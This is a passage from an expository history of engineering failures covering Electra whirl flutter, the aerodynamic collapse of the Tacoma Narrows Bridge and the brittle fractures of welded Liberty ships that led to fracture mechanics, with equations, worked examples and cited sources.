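The evidence from Texas was weaker. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* on that crash found "no positive indication of the cause" and reached whirl mode largely by elimination. Its most interesting evidence came from people on the ground who heard a loud noise, went outside and then saw a ball of fire. The noise must have begun about 33 seconds before the fire, including the roughly 14 seconds that sound takes to travel down from 15,000 feet. Whirl takes 20 to 40 seconds to destroy a wing, and the Board calculated that a whirling propeller would be extremely loud.

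Investigators never established what had weakened the mounts. FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra*, a later account by the American aviation regulator, attributes the weakness to hard landings, which were common while pilots were learning to fly the Electra. The Board was less certain. Passengers disagreed about whether the Indiana aircraft had landed hard in Chicago that day, and the Board thought earlier damage to the wing, or to both the wing and the engine housings, was most likely. It found no hard landing in the Texas aircraft's history and no damage that definitely preceded the breakup. The wind tunnel tests are strong evidence that whirl could destroy an Electra with weak mounts, but they do not show what weakened the mounts.

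### Whirl flutter before the Electra

Reed's *Propeller-Rotor Whirl Flutter*, a NASA review from the 1960s, credits Taylor and Browne with discovering whirl flutter analytically in 1938, 21 years before the Texas crash, and calls the events of 1960 a "rediscovery". Until then, whirl flutter had not been a practical concern. *The Electra Enigma*, a WAHS article on the aircraft's history, states that the Electra's design calculations did not include whirl mode, despite 60,000 hours of wind tunnel tests.

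Designers who had read Taylor and Browne might still not have saved the aircraft. Reed notes that an undamaged Electra had an adequate margin of safety against whirl flutter, so a designer who checked the aircraft as designed would have found it safe. Finding the danger required repeating the calculation with a damaged engine mount, which the regulations did not yet require.

The regulator cut the Electra's normal top speed from 324 knots to 275, and five days later to 225. Lockheed redesigned the engine mounts and their housings and strengthened the wing, and no Electra has since crashed because of whirl flutter. In October 1964 the regulator changed its flutter rule to require designers to include the forces produced when a propeller tilts or shifts, and to check for flutter after structural parts, including engine mounts, fail. New regulations adopted that November kept these requirements.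 The FAA also sees the two crashes as an early step towards damage tolerance, a design method that assumes cracks exist and requires finding them before they become dangerous.

The accidents also led to new research. NASA engineers worked out how whirl flutter depends on stiffness, damping and the position of the engine's pivot. They found that a mount equally stiff vertically and sideways can be more prone to whirl than one much less stiff in one of those directions. Reed and a colleague then tested propellers with hinged blades, which designers were considering for aircraft that take off vertically. With the hinges in one position, the model fluttered with its hub circling in the direction the propeller spun, which their theory had not predicted.

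## The Tacoma Narrows collapse and the aerodynamics of bridges

By 1940 aircraft designers had a working theory of flutter, but bridge designers still treated the wind as a steady sideways push, much as they had since the fall of the Tay Bridge. By that standard the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was strong enough. *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (Cheruku, 2018) reports that it was designed for winds of 120 miles an hour. On 7 November 1940, four months after it opened, it collapsed in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Since wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, the steady push that morning was only about an eighth of the push it was designed for.

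### A long, narrow deck

A suspension bridge hangs its deck from cables that pass over tall towers. At Tacoma, the towers stood 2,800 feet apart and the two cables 39 feet apart. A solid steel plate girder 8 feet deep stiffened each side of the deck. The span was about 72 times the width of the deck and 350 times the depth of its girders. Cheruku gives the corresponding ratios for the Golden Gate Bridge as 47 and 168.

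Clark Eldridge's original design had trusses 25 feet deep and would have cost $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a consulting engineer from New York, replaced the trusses with the shallow girders and cut the cost to $6.4 million. Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, which accounts for the stiffness a bridge gets from its own weight. A heavy deck pulls the cables taut, so a passing vehicle hardly changes their shape. On a long span, deep trusses therefore seemed to add little. This reasoning was sound for traffic, but it left out how wind could lift or twist the deck. Moisseiff's deck was also very light, with less than a third of the Golden Gate's weight per foot.

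Wind had wrecked flexible bridge decks before. *Twin Views of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* (Fuller, Lang and Lang, 2000), a guide for physics teachers, lists ten suspension bridges that wind or other repeated forces destroyed between 1818 and 1889. Later nineteenth-century engineers built heavier and stiffer decks, and John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge, completed in 1883, to be stable in wind. But by the 1930s, according to the Washington State transport department's history *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, the leading designers blamed the early collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. No major suspension bridge had fallen for fifty years, probably partly because Roebling's generation had built them so stiff. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, the engineer J. K. Finch reviewed the old cases and wrote that the difficulties were not new but "had simply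 been forgotten".

### The morning of 7 November

The deck rose and fell in waves even during construction, and people nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie. The largest waves measured about five feet from crest to trough. Engineers installed hydraulic buffers, tied down the side spans, and ran diagonal ties from the middle of the deck to the main cables. None of this stopped the main span from moving, and the toll authority hired F. B. Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to find a remedy.

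Farquharson was at the bridge that morning with a surveyor's telescope, a stopwatch and a camera. As Griggs (2022) recounts, the deck was moving up and down 38 times a minute, in waves about three feet from crest to trough. This was faster than usual, but the motion was still vertical, as in earlier months. Soon after 10 o'clock the deck suddenly began to twist. One half of the span tilted left while the other tilted right, with a still point in the middle. The twisting settled at 12 cycles a minute, and accounts put its greatest angle at 35 to 45 degrees each way. According to *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015), the first 600-foot section of roadway fell at 11.02. Almost all the rest of the main span followed about six minutes later. The only death was a dog in an abandoned car.

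The collapse is famous because of footage that most viewers have seen at the wrong speed. The camera recorded the twisting at 16 frames a second, but the technicians who copied the film to video assumed 24, so on video the deck twists 18 times a minute, 50 per cent too fast.

### Resonance with gusts

Two days after the collapse, the *New York Times* compared the bridge to a pendulum that someone taps at just the right moments. According to this explanation, gusts hit the deck at its natural frequency and built up a resonance.

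Gusts are too irregular to keep up such a rhythm. *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* (2013) quotes the mathematicians Lazer and McKenna, who asked whether such precise conditions could have existed in a powerful storm. The wind also blew across the bridge, while the deck moved up and down. Fuller and colleagues note that in earlier months the deck had sometimes moved several feet in winds of 3 or 4 miles an hour and at other times stayed still in winds of 35.

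### Resonance with vortices

A steady wind can produce a rhythmic force of its own. When air flows past a blunt object, it cannot follow the surface all the way round. It curls into vortices behind the object, which break away from the top and the bottom alternately, and each one tugs the object up or down as it leaves. Engineers call this vortex shedding. Its frequency is

$$f = \frac{SU}{D},$$

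where $U$ is the wind speed, $D$ is the height of the object facing the wind, and $S$, the Strouhal number, depends on its shape. Cheruku uses 0.11 for the Tacoma deck. At 42 miles an hour, or 61.6 feet per second, an 8-foot girder should shed vortices at

$$f = \frac{0.11 \times 61.6}{8} \approx 0.85 \text{ cycles per second}.$$

The deck twisted at 0.2 cycles per second, and the vortices would have pushed on it about four times in each cycle. The wind would have had to drop to about 10 miles an hour for the vortices to match the twisting.

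Vortex shedding is a better explanation of the everyday vertical motion. The same formula gives 37 cycles a minute at a wind speed of about 31 miles an hour, not far from what Farquharson saw, and vortices can synchronize with a structure that is already moving. A 1952 University of Washington bulletin attributed the bridge's motions to vortices. *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the report of the federal board that investigated the collapse, had found no sharp link between wind speed and frequency and attributed the vertical motion to turbulence. Whatever its cause, the vertical motion was self-limiting because its damping increased as the waves grew.

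### Flutter in twisting alone

The twisting did not limit itself. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, a 2010 course note, describes it with one equation for the angle $\theta$ of the deck:

$$\theta'' + (b - a)\,\theta' + \omega^2\theta = 0.$$

Here $b$ is the damping in the structure, $\omega$ is the natural frequency of twisting in radians per second, and $a$ is the effect of the wind on the damping. In a light wind $a$ is negative, so the air adds to the damping. As the wind speed rises, $a$ increases and eventually exceeds $b$. The total damping is then negative, and the amplitude of any small twist grows in proportion to $e^{(a-b)t/2}$. If $a$ exceeds $b$ by 0.02 per second, for example, and the deck twists once every five seconds, the amplitude grows by 5 per cent in each cycle and doubles in a little more than a minute.

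The steady wind supplies the energy and the deck determines the frequency, much as a violin string vibrates at its own pitch under a steadily moving bow. Engineers call this single-mode torsional flutter because the deck only twists, while wing flutter usually needs bending as well.

The best evidence for this explanation dates from 1941, when a Professor Dunn at the California Institute of Technology put a model of a short length of the deck in a wind tunnel and let it twist. Above a critical wind speed the damping turned negative, and it became more negative as the speed rose. Resonance would have produced the largest motion near one wind speed and less motion above it. The board included Dunn's tests in its report, but in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, Scanlan (2002) suspected that too few people had read the report.

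Scanlan and K. Yusuf Billah restated the case in a 1991 paper for physics teachers. They argued that the wind amplifies the twisting more strongly the faster it blows, which would not happen in a resonance. They also distinguished vortices that form behind any blunt object, at their own rhythm, from vortices that form because the deck is twisting and so share its rhythm. An article archived by Internet Scout quotes their concession that the motion fits a loose definition of resonance if the deck itself causes the periodic pushes. The dispute is therefore partly about how to define resonance and partly about the source of the rhythm, which is a factual question.

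### How vortices could feed the twisting

Negative damping describes the effect of the air without explaining it. Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, look for a mechanism in the vortices that the deck's own motion creates. They start from a model that Allan Larsen published in 2000:

1. The deck twists through level with its windward edge rising. A vortex forms on top, just behind the windward girder, and its low pressure pulls that edge further up.
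2. The vortex drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed. Meanwhile the deck reaches its greatest tilt and starts to turn back.
3. If the vortex has passed the centre line by then, it pulls up the far side, which is now rising, and adds more energy. If it is still on the windward side, it pulls against the motion.

When a vortex takes exactly one full cycle to cross, the gains and losses cancel. For a deck of width $B$ that twists once every $P$ seconds, this gives a critical wind speed of

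$$U = \frac{4B}{P}.$$

For a deck 39 feet wide that twists with a period of 5 seconds, the critical speed is about 31 feet per second, or 21 miles an hour. At 42 miles an hour, a vortex would cross the deck in half a cycle and pull it in the direction it was already moving throughout the crossing. Resistance to twisting matters because, by the formula, a deck that twists back and forth twice as fast has twice the critical speed.

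Larsen's model agrees with the wind tunnel results near the critical speed but not at speeds well above it, so Green and Unruh made two changes. In their model the vortex grows while it is still attached to the windward girder, so it pulls hard when the deck is turning fastest, and it weakens as it leaves the far edge. The revised model fits the damping measurements of 1941 over a wide range of speeds. The fit is less impressive because the model has four adjustable parameters, and because Green and Unruh based its form partly on computer simulations whose errors could reach 50 per cent at some points. Their most direct evidence is the film of the collapse, which shows cement dust caught in a large vortex as the roadway broke up. The vortex drifted across the deck roughly as the simulations predicted.

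### What started the twisting

The bridge had stood in winds of up to 35 miles an hour without twisting, although Larsen's model gives a critical speed for twisting of 21 miles an hour. The difference suggests that something had prevented the twisting until that morning, and Fuller and colleagues think it was the diagonal ties at mid-span. The two halves of the deck can twist in opposite directions only if the main cables shift lengthwise relative to the deck, and tight ties resist that shift. At about 10 o'clock the clamp that joined the ties to the north cable came loose and began sliding back and forth over about 42 inches.

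The board thought it "reasonably certain" that the cable clamp was the first part to fail, and that its failure probably started the twisting. The clamp certainly slid, because it broke hundreds of wires in the cable. The broken wires do not show whether it slid just before the twisting began or because of the twisting.

Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, propose that the deck could have started twisting without any part breaking. They modelled the deck and cables with no wind or damping, and set the deck moving up and down. Small vertical waves were stable, but waves above a certain size transferred energy to twisting, because a cable's resistance is not proportional to how far it moves. The effect was strongest for motions with many short waves, like those of 7 November. This could explain why larger but longer waves in earlier months had not led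 to twisting.

In Arioli and Gazzola's model, for the three wave patterns closest to the one seen that morning, the deck starts to twist only when the waves measure 3.3 to 4.6 metres from crest to trough. They consider this consistent with the film, but the waves Farquharson recorded just before the twisting began were much smaller, at about 0.9 metres.

Green and Unruh had objected to an earlier theory of this kind, in which the deck's hangers go slack, because Farquharson had walked out on the twisting deck and reported that they were not slack. They also pointed out that all suspension bridges have cables that behave this way, and most of these bridges stay up. Researchers have kept proposing new explanations. *A theoretical approach to the interaction between buckling and resonance instabilities* (2008) combined buckling under wind pressure with resonance from gusts, but left the comparison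 with real cases to later work. The slipped clamp remains the simplest explanation, and it is compatible with flutter, which needs only a small twist to start growing.

### From model tests to flutter derivatives

The board's report appeared in March 1941, less than five months after the collapse. According to its conclusions, which Griggs reprints, the bridge could safely resist every steady force that designers usually considered, but it failed because it was extraordinarily flexible and could absorb little energy from moving forces. The board did not settle whether streamlining the girders would have reduced the vertical motion, and it had some evidence that streamlining would have made the twisting worse. Days before the collapse, the toll authority had approved curved deflectors to streamline the girders, based on Farquharson's model tests.

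Farquharson was already using a model that could move like the real bridge, reportedly the first of its kind. Most earlier models had shown only how a bridge behaved under steady loads. His laboratory later built a moving model of the replacement bridge at one-fiftieth scale. The new bridge opened in October 1950, with cables 60 feet apart, open trusses 33 feet deep and gratings in the roadway to let air through. From 1943 a federal advisory board coordinated research on other suspension bridges. Archives West's *United States Public Roads Administration Advisory Board* lists Farquharson and all three of the 1941 investigators as members of the board.

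Farquharson and a colleague, Vincent, also tested models of short sections of several bridge decks. Section models are cheaper than a model of a whole bridge. The Golden Gate's deck proved strongly unstable in twisting, as Tacoma's had, and engineers added a horizontal truss along the bottom of the deck in about 1955.

Designers still had no general way to turn such tests into a prediction for a full-size bridge. In 1948 Friedrich Bleich applied Theodorsen's formulas for the air forces on a wing. Scanlan calls them "clearly misapplied" there, because a bridge deck breaks up the flow. Scanlan had worked on aircraft flutter during the war. In 1971 he and his student Tomko kept the form of the aircraft equations but replaced the calculated forces with measured ones. In the notation that bridge engineers now use, the main terms of the twisting moment on each unit length of deck are

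$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho U^2 B^2\left[K A_1^*\frac{\dot h}{U} + K A_2^*\frac{B\dot\alpha}{U} + K^2 A_3^*\,\alpha\right], \qquad K = \frac{B\omega}{U}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of air, $U$ the wind speed, $B$ the width of the deck and $\omega$ the frequency of the motion in radians per second. The deck's vertical displacement is $h$, its twist is $\alpha$, and a dot means a rate of change. $A_1^*$, $A_2^*$ and $A_3^*$ are flutter derivatives, which depend on the shape of the deck and on $K$. $A_1^*$ gives the twisting effect of vertical motion, and $A_3^*$ slightly changes the deck's stiffness. A similar equation gives the lift.

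$A_2^*$ multiplies the speed of twisting, so it acts as damping. If $c$ is the structure's own damping per unit length, a deck that only twists will flutter when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\rho B^4\omega A_2^* > c.$$

When $A_2^*$ is negative, the wind damps the deck's twisting. On a deck like Tacoma's, $A_2^*$ becomes positive at higher wind speeds, a change of sign that Dunn had found thirty years earlier.

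To measure the derivatives, researchers can set a section model moving in a wind tunnel and record how the motion grows or dies away. They then add up the forces along the span, usually for dozens of natural vibrations, and solve for the wind speed at which flutter begins. Two research groups used such methods for the Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge in Japan, then the longest suspension span in the world. They predicted the response of a one-hundredth-scale model to within 10 per cent, but this did not test the methods against the bridge itself. Scanlan warned that slow air around a small model may not behave like a gale around a real deck. Engineers usually assume that sharp edges make the difference unimportant, but he considered this assumption mostly unverified.

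The 1971 equations therefore combine a borrowed theory with new measurements. They apply to bridges other than Tacoma Narrows, but only after someone has tested each deck shape, just as a stress-life curve requires tests of the metal.

### Safe bridges and wrong textbooks

The replacement bridge opened 21 years before Scanlan and Tomko's paper and 41 years before Billah and Scanlan's. Engineers could build it without agreeing on the cause of the collapse. The 1941 board had said that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and that further research would make such bridges cheaper. Roebling's generation had known that deep trusses worked, and engineers could use a moving model to test whether a particular deck was stable even if nobody could explain the airflow around it. Scanlan knew of no comparable catastrophe after 1940. According to WSDOT,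 the American government now requires wind tunnel tests for bridges built with federal money.

The collapse was a major reason for this work. Von Kármán brought aircraft engineers' knowledge of flutter to the board, but bridge designers had shown little interest in it before 1940. Scanlan calls the collapse the "critical triggering episode" of modern bridge aeroelasticity.

Physics students learned instead that the bridge collapsed because of resonance. In the early 1960s the physicist Franklin Miller turned the footage into a short classroom film, in which a title marks the start of "resonance vibration". David Halliday and Robert Resnick's widely used textbooks printed photographs of the bridge in their section on resonance. Engineers had contributed to the confusion, since Farquharson himself had written of "intense resonant oscillation". Nine years after Billah and Scanlan's correction,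 Fuller and colleagues wrote in their guide that the collapse was not a case of resonance, but they also reprinted an older lesson that recommends matching frequencies as the most satisfying explanation for students outside science. In 2010 MIT OpenCourseWare noted that many differential equations textbooks still gave the resonance explanation, which it called worthless.

The textbooks' error probably did little harm to bridges, because designers relied on wind tunnel tests. A designer who trusted the textbooks instead would have looked for a periodic force in the wind that matched the deck's natural frequency, found none, and judged the Tacoma deck safe.

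## The Liberty ship fractures and fracture mechanics

American ships began to crack two years after the Tacoma collapse. Investigators had hundreds of fractures to compare, rather than a single failure, and they also had pieces of the broken steel.

American yards built more than 6,000 ships during the war, according to Imhoff (2015). These included 2,710 Liberty ships, plain cargo vessels 441 feet long. To save time, the yards made large sections in advance and welded them together instead of riveting them. Several of the new ships fractured badly in the winter of 1942–43, and the government appointed a Board of Investigation, which published its final report in July 1946.

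### How many ships broke

The Board examined 4,694 welded merchant ships of all types, including tankers and Liberty ships. TWI reports that 970 of them, about one in five, had fractures, most of which were not disastrous. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) gives the Board's figure for complete fractures of the main deck or the bottom as 25. Eight of those ships were lost at sea, and two others broke in two but survived. Structural failures killed 26 people. *Liberty ships and SS Schenectady*, a set of lecture notes that draws on the Board's report, adds that four of the eight lost ships broke in two and the crews abandoned the other four, which brings the number of ships that broke in two to six.

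Some sources give much larger numbers. Kobayashi's *Brittle fracture of Liberty Ships* counts 1,441 incidents on the 970 ships, 1,031 of them on Liberty ships, but one ship could have several. It also says that more than 200 Liberty ships sank or were beyond repair, a figure that seems to come from a count that included ships with serious but repairable damage. Cotterell's *The past, present, and future of fracture mechanics* (2002) gives 145 Liberty ships lost or dangerously weakened. That is more than the 132 major casualties that the American National Bureau of Standards reported among ships of all types up to March 1946, so it probably covers other ships or a longer period.

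The tanker *Schenectady* was one of the two that broke and survived. According to a contemporary description quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Fracture*, the noise carried at least a mile. The deck and sides split almost instantly, and only the bottom plating held. The middle rose so far that no water came in, and the yard later repaired the ship. The air temperature was 23°F (−5°C). Later in 1943, the Liberty ship *John P. Gaines* split in two at sea off the Aleutian Islands, in air close to freezing. The crack ran straight through the plates, not along the welds.

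### Notches, cold steel and continuous plating

According to the Board, the fractures required both a notch and steel that was brittle around notches at the temperatures in which ships sailed. A notch here means any abrupt change of shape, such as the square corner of a cargo hatch, the blunt end of a stiffener or a gap in a weld. The Board found nothing wrong with the usual method of calculating the average stress in a hull.

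The best evidence on individual ships comes from *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949). Williams and Ellinger received steel from 60 broken ships at the National Bureau of Standards. A brittle crack leaves herringbone ridges on the broken edge that point back to its origin, and each fracture they examined led back to a notch. On one Liberty ship, an inch-long crack had started at the sharp corner of a ladder opening cut by hand with a torch. On another ship, cracks had started at hatch corners on both sides. One stopped where a mooring post stiffened the deck, while the other crossed the deck and ran down the side of the hull. Most of the fractures happened between 30 and 40°F, and none is known to have started above 56°F (13°C).

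Welding contributed to the fractures partly because inexperienced welders left defects from which cracks could start. TWI reports that half the fractures in tankers like the *Schenectady* began in welds away from any awkward design detail. Welding also turned the hull into one continuous sheet of steel, whereas in a riveted ship a crack usually stopped at the edge of the plate where it began. Sinclair (2008), in *US built merchant ship structural failures*, summarizes a history of the Liberty ships in which British researchers compared riveted and welded sister ships and found little difference in how they handled stress, so the advantage of riveting was mainly that it stopped cracks.

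The tanker *Capitan* shows how small faults could combine. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, found that something, probably bumps against a mooring post, had earlier bent a steel strip along the top of the ship's side and left small cracks beside the welds. The ship still had these cracks when it was towed to Baltimore in December 1948. During the tow, the air temperature fell from 69°F to 34°F in twelve hours while the sea stayed at about 78°F. The exposed strip shrank more than the warmer hull below it, which put the strip in tension just as the cold made it brittle. A gale added stress, and the ship broke in two, although its steel had met every standard in force when the yard bought it.

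The Board concluded, probably wrongly, that residual stresses from welding contributed little to the fractures. In 1956 the British engineer Alan Wells published tests on welded plates a yard square, each with a fine saw cut at the weld. He cooled the plates with dry ice before pulling them apart. Many of those that had cracked at the saw cut during welding broke at low loads, and some broke from cooling alone. Those cracks stopped where the tension left by the weld ended. Cotterell therefore lists residual stress among the conditions that welding creates for brittle fracture.

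### Why ordinary tests missed the danger

Samples of the broken plates generally passed the standard tests. A smooth bar of ship steel, pulled slowly at room temperature, stretches a good deal before it breaks. Paul Ludwik had explained in 1909 how the same steel could also snap. Steel can fail by yielding, in which its crystals slide, or by cleavage, in which they split. Cold greatly raises the stress needed for yielding but hardly changes that for cleavage. Below a certain temperature, cleavage takes less stress than yielding, so the steel breaks before it stretches. Engineers call this change the ductile-to-brittle transition.

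A notch raises the temperature at which steel changes from ductile to brittle. The surrounding metal keeps the metal at the notch's root from yielding freely, so the local stress can become high enough for cleavage at a temperature where a smooth bar would still stretch. This is why an inspector could approve a plate that later broke in harbour.

The Charpy impact test reproduces these conditions. A pendulum breaks a small notched bar with one blow, and the height of its swing afterwards shows how much energy the bar absorbed. Williams and Ellinger usually broke four bars from a plate at each temperature. They defined the plate's transition temperature as the one at which the bars absorbed 15 foot-pounds, about 20 joules. They chose this criterion because it seemed reasonable from experience and an American boiler code already used it, not because it came from a theory of fracture.

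They then compared plates where a ship's fracture had started with plates where one had stopped. The table gives the average energy the plates absorbed at the temperature at which each ship broke.

| Plate thickness | Fracture started in plate, foot-pounds | Fracture ended in plate, foot-pounds |
|---|---|---|
| ¾ inch or more | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Less than ¾ inch | 5.9 | 12.2 |

Among the thinner plates, the average transition temperature was 112°F (44°C) where fractures had started and 53°F (12°C) where they had ended. The lowest for any plate in which a fracture started was 69°F (21°C), so all of these plates were colder than their transition temperatures when the ships broke. The energy measurements covered only eight or nine plates in each group, and nobody knew the load on any plate when it failed. Even so, the result was useful because chemical composition and ordinary strength showed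 no obvious connection with where the ships had cracked.

In Britain, Constance Tipper at Cambridge took on the metallurgical investigation. The University of Cambridge's *Constance Tipper* credits her with showing that the steel, rather than the welding, caused the fractures, and that it became brittle below a critical temperature. Ludwik had already explained such a transition, and the National Bureau of Standards had told the US Coast Guard in May 1943 that most hot-rolled steels were sensitive to notches at low temperatures. Tipper's contribution was to trace the ship fractures to this property and devise a test for it. According to Sinclair's summary, American ship steel contained less manganese in proportion to its carbon than British steel, so it became brittle at higher temperatures than British steel did, which helps explain why British welded ships cracked less often.

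According to the University of Cambridge, the full implications of her explanation were not recognized until the 1950s. As late as 1953, Almen, a General Motors researcher, argued in *Brittle Structural Failures With Emphasis on Welded Ships* that welded hulls had lost some structural advantage that riveting had provided. He was right, but tougher steel could make up for the loss.

### How the fractures declined

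Shipyards acted before anyone had a full explanation. They rounded hatch corners, improved their welding and fitted crack arrestors. To make an arrestor, workers cut a long slot in the deck or side and riveted a strap over it, so that a crack would run into the slot and stop. According to Sinclair, about 1,000 existing Liberty ships received arrestors.

The arrestors also provided evidence about why cracks spread. They stopped the cracks, so Williams and Ellinger concluded that each crack had spread mainly because its tip was a severe notch that moved along with it. If cracks had instead spread because each broken plate shifted its load onto the next, a slot would have done little to stop them.

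Cambridge's *Fracture* reports that fractures affected about 30 per cent of Liberty ships at the start of the programme and 5 per cent after design changes. It describes the early fractures as catastrophic, but the whole fleet had only 25 complete fractures, so the 30 per cent must include much smaller cracks. The design changes may not explain the whole drop, because newer ships had also been through fewer winters. Tougher steel explains little of the wartime improvement, since according to Kobayashi steel mills began making special steel for welded ships only after the war.

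Better structural details did not make the old plates safe. In February 1952 the tankers *Pendleton* and *Fort Mercer* both broke in two in the same storm off New England. Both had the four crack arrestors the rules required, according to the Mariners' Museum's *Brittle fracture when ships split in two* (2021). In a letter included in Williams and Meyerson's report on the *Capitan*, the Ship Structure Committee, the government body that sponsored the research, called arrestors "only a defensive solution". The longer-term remedy was to set a minimum toughness for the steel. In 1957 Lloyd's Register, which sets standards for ships, began requiring steel to absorb at least 47 joules in a Charpy test at 0°C, according to TWI. This is more than twice the 15 foot-pounds (about 20 joules) that Williams and Ellinger had used.

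A Charpy test can rank steels and show which ones turn brittle, but engineers cannot use it to calculate how long a crack can safely grow in a deck under a given stress. The theory that made this calculation possible had begun with research on glass.

### Griffith's energy balance

Inglis's 1913 formula for the stress at a crack tip took no account of the crack's length. A. A. Griffith, an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in England, met this problem while studying how filing and polishing affect machine parts under repeated loads. In *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids* (Griffith, 1920), he pointed out that by Inglis's calculation a scratch one ten-thousandth of an inch deep should weaken a shaft as much as a groove of the same shape a hundred times deeper, but experiments showed otherwise. The calculation also implied that ordinary scratches would multiply the stress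 by two to six, yet in most published tests they lowered strength by less than 20 per cent.

Either the calculated stresses were wrong, or materials did not simply break when the highest stress reached a limit. To find out, Griffith scratched a soft iron wire in a spiral and pulled it. The scratches made the wire twist, and above a certain load some of the twist remained after he removed the load, which meant the metal at the scratches had yielded. This happened at a quarter to a third of the load at which the whole wire yielded. The scratches had raised the stress three or four times, so the calculated stresses were right and the rule about the highest stress had to be wrong.

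Griffith replaced it with a comparison of energies. A stretched plate stores energy, as a spring does. When a crack lengthens, the material on either side of it relaxes and releases some of that energy, but breaking the bonds to make new surfaces uses energy up. Consider half of a crack of total length $2a$ in a wide, thin plate under stress $\sigma$. For each unit of the plate's thickness, the energy released is

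$$\frac{\pi\sigma^2a^2}{2E},$$

and the energy needed for the two new surfaces is $2\gamma a$, where $\gamma$ is the energy per unit area of surface. If the crack doubles in length, it needs twice as much energy but releases four times as much. Beyond some length, each further step releases more than it costs, and the crack runs by itself. Setting the two rates of change equal gives the breaking stress,

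$$\sigma_f = \sqrt{\frac{2E\gamma}{\pi a}}.$$

Quadrupling a crack's length halves the breaking stress. The critical length does not depend on the size of the structure, so a crack is no safer in a large ship than in a small one. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Fracture Mechanics* retells a story about a ship's cook who noticed a crack in the galley deck. His superiors told him it was tiny compared with the ship. Each time rough weather lengthened the crack, he painted the date at its tip, until the ship broke in two. Salvagers recovered the half with his marks on it.

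Griffith tested the formula on glass because glass stays elastic almost until it breaks, and because he could estimate its surface energy from measurements at high temperatures. The formula accurately predicted the effect of crack length. He put the strength of flawless glass at about 2,000 newtons per square millimetre, but ordinary glass broke at 170. He inferred that ordinary glass must contain flaws a few thousandths of a millimetre long.

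### Orowan, Irwin and the energy of yielding

Cotterell writes that engineers saw little use for Griffith's work until the late 1940s, because he had tested glass, one of the most brittle materials, and small samples of metal showed no obvious effect of size. If investigators of the ship fractures cited him at all, they did so only to show that notches mattered.

The formula also greatly underestimated the strength of cracked steel. If the surface energy of steel is about 1 joule per square metre, the formula predicts that any crack with a half-length above 0.03 millimetres would run at the *Schenectady*'s deck stress of 68 newtons per square millimetre, so no ship could have left the dock.

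Steel around a crack tip yields before it separates, even when the fracture looks perfectly brittle, and the yielding takes far more energy than breaking the bonds. The physicist Egon Orowan used X-rays to measure how deep the yielded layer was beneath the fracture surface in mild steel. George Irwin, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, used this measurement to estimate that yielding at around 0°C took about 2,000 times the surface energy. In 1948 he proposed replacing the surface energy in Griffith's equation with the energy of yielding, and Orowan published the same idea a year later. With 2,000 times the energy, the critical half-length in the example rises from 0.03 to about 58 millimetres, which is long enough for an inspector to see the crack.

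### Stress intensity and toughness

Griffith's method requires a calculation of the energy in the whole structure, which is difficult for a complicated shape. During the 1950s Irwin showed that engineers could work from the stress near the crack tip instead. At a small distance $r$ straight ahead of any sharp crack that is being pulled open, the stress is close to

$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\pi r}}.$$

The pattern is always the same, and only the factor $K$, the stress intensity, changes with the load, the crack length and the shape of the part. For a central crack of length $2a$ in a wide plate,

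$$K = \sigma\sqrt{\pi a}.$$

The calculated stress at the tip is still infinite, as in Inglis's solution, but that no longer prevents a prediction. Two cracks with the same $K$ have the same stresses around their tips, so if one runs, the other should too. The value of $K$ at which a crack runs is the material's fracture toughness, $K_c$. A laboratory can measure it on one cracked sample, and a designer can apply it to a different structure made of the same material. $K_c$ is related to Griffith's approach by $K_c = \sqrt{EG_c}$, where $G_c$ is the energy needed to extend the crack by a unit of area.

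Suppose a steel has a toughness of 50 MPa√m and carries a stress of 150 megapascals. (One megapascal, or MPa, is one newton per square millimetre.) The critical half-length is

$$a = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{K_c}{\sigma}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{50}{150}\right)^2 \approx 0.035\ \text{metres},$$

or 35 millimetres, so a crack 70 millimetres long is about to run. Other values give very different results:

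| Toughness, MPa√m | Stress, MPa | Critical half-length, mm |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 150 | 9 |
| 50 | 150 | 35 |
| 100 | 150 | 141 |
| 50 | 68 | 172 |

Halving the toughness, as cold weather might, cuts the critical length to a quarter. At the *Schenectady*'s average deck stress, steel with a toughness of 50 would tolerate a crack about a third of a metre long. The tanker broke from a much smaller defect, so the steel must have been less tough, or the stress around the weld much higher than average, or both.

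Ordinary ship steel does not suit this theory well, because the zone of yielded metal at the crack tip has to be small compared with the crack. For a thin plate with yield stress $\sigma_Y$, Irwin estimated the width of that zone as

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{K}{\sigma_Y}\right)^2.$$

With $K$ at 50 and a yield stress of 250, typical of mild steel, the zone is about 13 millimetres wide, more than a third of the critical half-length in the worked example. In a very strong steel that yields at 1,500, the zone is about a third of a millimetre. *The Contributions of George Irwin to Elastic-Plastic Fracture Mechanics Development* (2000) confirms that Irwin knew $K$ applied only to strong materials of low toughness and encouraged others to extend the theory to ordinary ones. Wells later did so by measuring how far a crack opens at its tip before it spreads.

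### Did the ships start fracture mechanics?

Griffith published the central idea of fracture mechanics more than twenty years before the *Schenectady* broke, and he was thinking about scratched machine parts. In *Comments on Discovery and Invention* (1986), a talk reprinted by iMechanica, Irwin said that all the methods of analysis the field needed had existed before the end of the war or very soon after it. These dates do not support Kobayashi's claim that the accidents "marked the birth of the fracture mechanics", though many engineering courses teach something similar.

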